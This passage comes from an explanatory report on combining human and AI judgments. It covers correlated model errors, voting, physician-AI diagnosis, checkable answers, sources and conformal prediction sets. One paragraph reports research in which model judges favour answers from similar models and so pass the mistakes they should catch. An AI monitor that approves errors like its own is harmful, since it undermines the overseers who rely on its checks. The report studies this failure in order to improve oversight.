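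Whether it is worth hiring a lawyer also depends on how many questions there are to refer. Suppose finding the lawyer and agreeing a contract costs 1,000 points, on top of the fee for each question. A single user with 100 tax questions would save only 250 points by referring them instead of leaving them blank, so the contract isn't worth it for her. An organisation with 20 such users would save 5,000 points on its 2,000 questions.

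An organisation can also pay experts to label more of the kinds of cases the AI gets wrong and ask the developer to retrain it on them, buy a different system for those cases, or stop using AI for them. It can check before deployment whether routing would help, as Dvijotham and colleagues did for the five tuberculosis systems. A clinic with one of the two strongest systems would learn that passing X-rays to those radiologists based on the AI's confidence was unlikely to help, and could spend the radiologists' time on other work.

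An organisation that has these options may not use them. A lender may lose little when its AI turns down people who would have repaid, since the applicants bear most of the harm and the lender may never find out. It then has little reason to pay for a specialist, even when its staff know exactly which applications the AI gets wrong.

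## Second opinions and new evidence

A user may have no tax lawyer or ornithologist to ask, but she can usually find another person or AI system about as good as herself or the AI she already uses. If she trusts neither the AI nor herself on a case, a third judgment helps only if it is more likely to be right than wrong and doesn't repeat the mistakes of the first two.

### Votes among weak judges

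Suppose three judges answer a yes-or-no question and the majority decides. If each is right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, then

> majority accuracy = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

A majority vote of three judges is right when all three are right or exactly two are. If each judge is right 60% of the time and they err independently, those chances are 0.216 and 0.432, so the vote is right 64.8% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 35.2% of the time, because voting amplifies the judges' tendency to be right or wrong. If the three always err together, the vote is right as often as one judge alone.

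Judges who are right less than half the time can still gain from voting when a question has more than two options. In R, the failure region from the thousand-question example, suppose three independent judges are each 40% accurate and spread their errors evenly over the four wrong options. The right option gets 40% of the votes on average, and each wrong one gets 15%. If the user picks one of the three answers at random whenever they all differ, she will be right 46% of the time. But if every judge who errs chooses the same tempting wrong option, the vote is between two answers, and accuracy falls to 35.2%. She therefore needs to know how often the judges give the *same* wrong answer, as well as how often they are wrong together.

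If a wrong answer loses 10 points and a blank loses 4, the vote, which is right 46% of the time, loses 5.4 points per question on average. That is better than the 6 she loses by accepting the AI's answer, but worse than leaving a blank. She may do better to answer only when she and the AI agree. If the two are independent and their errors are spread evenly across the wrong options, they agree on 25% of the questions in R, and their shared answer is right 64% of the time. That is just above the 60% needed for answering to beat leaving a blank.

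### Asking another language model

Agreement between two language models is weaker evidence than this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two leaderboards. One was Stanford's Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions. The other was run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and had 349 models and 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong on a Helm question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random picks among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

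Suppose two models each answer 40% of the questions in R correctly, independently of each other, and choose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both err. They agree on the right answer in 16% of cases and on a wrong one in 21.6%. Their agreement therefore raises the chance that an answer is right only from 40% to 43%, which is too little for a user to treat it as confirmation.

Choosing a model from another company helps less than one might expect. On Helm, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer about two percentage points more often than other pairs, once the researchers allowed for accuracy. Accuracy mattered more. When one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher, agreement was about five points higher. On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a company and sharing a basic design each added about seven points. A Google model and one from the company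 Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions both missed, though the researchers know of no public link between them.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Geirhos and colleagues compared people with image-recognition networks using error consistency, which counts two different wrong answers as a match. Goel and colleagues' measure counts them as a disagreement and uses the probabilities the models assign to each option. Both measures allow for chance in the same way.

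Two independent models that are each 40% accurate on five-option questions would give the same answer 25% of the time. If they agree 50% of the time, their similarity is (0.50 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 0.33. The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The questions these models missed were presumably harder, but harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

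Both studies used multiple-choice questions. If some of the official answers are mistaken, strong models will agree on correct answers that the researchers mark wrong, which would exaggerate the overlap in their errors. The models all date from mid-2025 or earlier. A stronger second model is still likely to be right more often, even if its remaining errors are more typical of other models, so a user with access to one is usually better off taking its answer.

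She might instead ask a second model to check the first one's answer. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models passed 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model was the more accurate of the two. A second model similar to the first is therefore likely to approve the mistakes she wanted it to catch.

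Asking the same model again helps even less. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) tested language models on transcripts of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. The models had to work out which of two conventions each player used to read hints. When the transcript gave some evidence about a player, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11% of the time. But three separate answers from the same model were all wrong in 16% of cases for GPT-5.4-mini and 9% for Opus 5.5. If the errors had been independent, the figures would have been 3.4% and 0.15%.

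When one answer from Opus 5.5 was wrong, three more were all wrong too 78% of the time. Reasoning with 13 times as many tokens per answer did not make the model more accurate on these players. Mixing different Claude models reduced joint failures to 7.5%, even though the mixture was less accurate on average than Opus 5.5. Beaumaster and Schrater attribute most of the overlap in errors to some players being hard for every model to read, which changing models can't fix. This is one task with only two possible answers, but it suggests that the problem persists in recent models.

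### Asking another person

People share errors as well. Beaumaster and Schrater also analysed the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of people forecast world events. Three forecasters were all wrong together 2.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent, because some events surprised nearly everyone.

The researchers then adjusted for each question's difficulty and each forecaster's accuracy to see what else made people err together. Two members of the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as two people from different teams. For three members, the ratio was 1.21. Forecasters with the same training shared no more errors than those with different training (a ratio of 1.00, with an uncertainty of less than 0.01). The organisers assigned training at random but may not have assigned teams that way, so similar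 people may have ended up together. The analysis was also exploratory.

If seeing each other's answers does cause shared errors, the birdwatcher should send a friend the photograph without mentioning her own guess or the AI's. But question difficulty had a much larger effect than team membership, so even a friend who hasn't heard either guess will often misidentify the same wrens.

In a cancer diagnosis task reported in *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people working without AI were individually right 67.8% of the time. A majority vote of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right 75.6% of the time. When the researchers combined people's actual diagnoses, the vote was right only 70.5% of the time, which is about a third of the possible gain. People who had AI help during the task made more varied errors and gained more from voting, so someone who has used an AI may still be worth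 asking for a second opinion.

### Physicians and language models together

When a question has thousands of possible answers, wrong answers are less likely to match, so voting should work better. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. The researchers had 40,762 diagnoses from physicians, each a single disease or a ranked list. They also gave the cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for a ranked list of its five most likely diagnoses.

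Software matched different names for the same disease and then added up points. A diagnosis got one point for first place on someone's list, half a point for second, a third for third, and so on. The software weighted each model's points by how accurate that model had been on other cases, and each physician's points by how accurate physicians in general had been. Suppose two physicians and a model have equal weights, each ranks a different disease first, and all three rank sarcoidosis second. Sarcoidosis gets 1.5 points and each of the others gets 1, so sarcoidosis becomes the group's answer even though nobody ranked it first.

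| | Listed the right diagnosis, all cases | Listed it when a given model had missed it |
|---|---|---|
| One physician | 51% | 30% to 38% |
| Five physicians combined | 78% | 55% to 65% |

The ranges cover the five models. Physicians did worse on the cases a model missed, as expected if both found the same cases hard, but one physician could still supply about a third of the missing diagnoses. Adding a single physician's list improved every model, even though four of the five models were better than the average physician. Two models that were both wrong were more likely to share the same wrong first choice than a physician and a model that were both wrong. A physician giving a second opinion on a model's diagnosis therefore had an advantage over another model that her accuracy alone would not show.

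The potential gain was smaller on the hardest cases. When five physicians together had missed the diagnosis, a language model listed it only 17% to 32% of the time.

The platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over very common or very rare ones, so Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement as an upper limit on what to expect in a clinic. The software also combined the lists after the fact, using weights learned from cases with known answers, and no physician had to decide what to do with several conflicting lists.

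*Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study of the same platform, found that pooled diagnosis lists from as few as two physicians were more accurate than individual physicians' lists. Groups of nonspecialists also outperformed individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own field, which suggests that several colleagues can substitute for a specialist.

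A *hybrid confirmation tree* has a person and an AI judge each case separately and asks a second person only if they disagree. It needs fewer human judgments than a vote of all three but gives the same answers on yes-or-no questions, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares it with showing people an AI's advice and reports that keeping the judgments independent makes the combination more accurate.

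In a failure region, though, seeking a third opinion only when the person and the AI disagree can miss the cases that most need attention. If each is right 60% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they agree on the wrong answer in 28% of cases, and none of those cases gets a third opinion. A user who knows that a case lies in R should trust agreement less there, but to act on that doubt she would need someone whose judgment outweighs the other two.

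### How people use a second opinion

Most users have no software to weigh the opinions for them. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, ran three experiments on how people handle a second opinion alongside an AI's advice. Participants judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. The AI was right on 15. The second opinions came from crowdworkers who had judged the same reviews without seeing the AI's answers.

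In the first experiment, with 428 people, some saw only the AI's answer and others also saw a second opinion on every review. Second opinions led people to reject more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. When the opinions came from the crowdworkers who agreed with the AI most often, people rejected about 12 percentage points more of its wrong answers but also about 6 points more of its right ones. Since the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, the gain and the loss roughly cancelled out, and accuracy did not change significantly. Opinions from the crowdworkers who agreed with the AI least made people more confident in their correct decisions.

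This is partly because the second opinions were poor. Lu and colleagues chose the crowdworkers by how often they agreed with the AI, and the reported figures imply that the three groups were right on about 72%, 52% and 42% of the reviews. None was as accurate as the AI, and the last was worse than chance. The experiment shows that people gave weight to opinions that didn't deserve it, but it provides little evidence about what a good second opinion would do.

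The results also suggest that a second opinion is more useful where the AI is weak, as Lu and colleagues expect. With the changes of 12 and 6 points, the extra rejections help only if the AI is less than about 66% accurate. If people responded the same way where the AI was right 40% of the time, they would gain nearly five percentage points. However, this calculation assumes that the crowdworkers would be no worse on such cases, which may not be true.

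In the second experiment, 516 people saw the same kinds of opinion, labeled as coming from either another person or another AI. The label made little difference. Accuracy was significantly lower in two of the four groups with second opinions than in the group without them.

In the third, 336 people could request a second opinion, but only about a third of those with this option ever did. They were slightly more likely to ask when the AI was wrong (51% of reviews against 47%, in the group whose advisers usually agreed with the AI), but this could be due to chance. The 31 people in that group who asked accepted 47% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 61% for similar people who had no second opinions, and they didn't reject significantly more of its right ones. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69%, but that difference is too small to be sure of in a group that size.

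A user who knows where the AI errs could better judge when to ask for a second opinion. Lu and colleagues suggest that people also need to know where the second adviser errs to decide which one to trust when the two disagree.

### Evidence that changes the case

Unlike another judge's opinion of the same photograph, a recording of the bird's song gives the birdwatcher new information.

Suppose the AI labels a photographed bird a House Wren, several other species are possible, and labels like this one are right 40% of the time. Software that recognises bird songs from a recording confirms the label for 90% of House Wrens and wrongly confirms it for 20% of other birds. In 100 such cases, it confirms 36 right labels and 12 wrong ones, so a confirmed label has a 75% chance of being right. An unconfirmed label has about an 8% chance. At the penalties above, the birdwatcher should accept the confirmed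 labels and leave the rest blank, which loses 3.28 points per photograph on average, compared with 4 for leaving them all blank. Making the recording is worthwhile if the effort matters less to her than the 0.72 points it saves.

The calculation assumes that the song software's errors are independent of the AI's. This is plausible if the AI failed because of a bad camera angle, but less plausible if both systems learned from the same mislabelled sightings.

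If the software confirmed 50% of wrong labels instead of 20%, a confirmed label would have only a 55% chance of being right. She would leave the photograph unlabelled whether or not the software confirmed the label, so she would have no reason to make the recording.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Sometimes a user can check an AI's answer using only the information in the question, even when finding the answer would have been hard. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to 8,051. If an AI proposes 83 and 97, anyone with a calculator can confirm the answer in seconds, no matter how often the AI gets such problems wrong.

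Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an AI's explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people check the answer. In their main example, an AI answers that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, the user has to trust the answer or solve the maze herself. If the AI highlights the route, she can trace it to catch mistakes quickly, and she needs to solve only the mazes the AI got wrong.

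Fok and Weld reviewed 29 earlier tests of AI explanations. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing the AI's answers and confidence scores without explanations had worked as well. The pattern fits the argument, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves and may have known the results when they did so.

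Checking is especially useful to someone with several weak judges. Three independent judges who are each 40% accurate in R reach only 46% by voting. If the user can check each answer reliably, she needs only one of them to be right, which happens 78% of the time. A reliable check turns her into the perfect chooser described earlier. (If the three always err together, at least one of them is still right only 40% of the time, so she gains nothing from the other two.)

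A check is useful even when there is only one judge. If she can tell which 80 of the AI's 200 answers in R are right, she can accept those and leave the other 120 blank, for a loss of 480 points instead of 800. If she has to answer every question, guessing among the other four options for those 120 would get her another 30 right.

Checking an answer is not always easier than finding one. If the AI's route through a maze is broken, its answer was badly supported, but another route may exist, so the person checking may still have to search for one. A radiologist can look at a tumour that an AI has marked, but to confirm that a scan has no tumour, she has to read all of it. The mark helps her only if she can recognise a tumour. Similarly, a birdwatcher may learn that the AI based its label on the tail pattern but be unable to see whether the bird has that pattern.

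In other tasks, nothing available at the time can confirm the answer. An AI can list its reasons for expecting a borrower to repay, and the lender can confirm that each is accurate, but whether the borrower repays depends on what happens later. The same is true of predicting re-arrest. Many of the experiments in which explanations failed used tasks of this kind.

### Sources and contradictions

Language models often explain their answers to factual questions, and sometimes link to sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of explanations and links. The researchers asked 308 people difficult factual questions and showed them answers attributed to an invented model called Theta. Each person saw right and wrong answers, with and without an explanation, and with and without links. The researchers had produced the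 material beforehand with ChatGPT and Perplexity, a search service based on language models.

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers and more likely to accept right ones, though this increase was smaller than with explanations. An explanation comes from the same AI the user already doubts, while a source can give her information from somewhere else. If she rejects the AI's answer, a source can also give her the right one, which a warning about where the AI fails cannot do.

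This works only if she opens the source and it is relevant. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people rarely clicked on links, and other research in which language models supplied inaccurate or invented ones. They warn that people might treat the mere presence of links as a sign of quality. In their experiment, sources made people more confident in their answers.

People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. A contradiction is one of the few errors a user can detect without knowing the subject, because at least one of the conflicting statements must be false. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and these had arisen by accident, so something else about those three questions could have affected the result. A contradiction also doesn't show which statement is false, so the user still has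 to find the right answer, whereas a good source may contain it.

### Short lists instead of single answers

An AI can also offer several possible answers. A *prediction set* is a list that a developer builds to contain the right answer at a stated rate, such as 90%. In *conformal prediction*, a common method, the developer takes a few hundred cases with known answers and records the probability the model gave to the right answer in each. The developer then finds the threshold that 90% of those probabilities meet or exceed, say 8%. For a new case, the software lists every answer the model gives a probability of at least 8%. An exact guarantee needs a small correction for the number of cases. The list might contain one species for a photograph of a heron and three for a photograph of a wren.

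The method needs no assumption about how good the model is, though a poor model produces longer lists. It does assume that new cases are like the ones the developer used, and its 90% guarantee holds only on average across all new cases.

That average can hide a failure region. In the thousand-question example, if the lists contain the right answer for 97.5% of the questions outside R and only 60% of those inside it, the overall rate is exactly 90%. The user would be wrong to rely on that 90% inside R, and she may not be able to tell this from the lists, since a model that is confidently wrong produces short ones. If R later grows from a fifth of the questions to half, the overall rate falls to about 79%.

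A developer who knows about R can set a separate level for it, using only cases from R. The lists for R will then contain the right answer about 90% of the time, but they will be longer, and a list of four options out of five does little to narrow the user's choice. The developer also needs enough cases from R with known answers to set the level reliably.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) tested the method with people on three tasks. Some participants had no help, some saw lists of a fixed length, and some saw conformal lists, whose length varied with the model's uncertainty. On all three tasks, people with conformal lists were significantly more accurate than people with fixed-length lists, but they were not always faster than people with no help. Unlike a fixed-length list, a conformal list indicates by its length roughly how hard the case is for the model.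 These comparisons cover each task as a whole, so they do not show whether the lists would help in a region where the stated rate fails.

A list leaves the final choice to the user, and *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way to choose is not well defined. The list doesn't give the probability of each answer on it. Suppose that inside R, two-answer lists contain the right answer 70% of the time, while the model's single best answer is right 40% of the time. If the user tosses a coin between the two, she will be right 35% of the time, which is worse than taking the single answer. To do better, she has to pick correctly at least 58% of the time when the right answer is on the list.

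She may be able to do that even if she could never have named the bird. Choosing between a Cactus Wren and a House Wren is easier than choosing among every wren in the field guide, and she knows from the list which two pages to compare.
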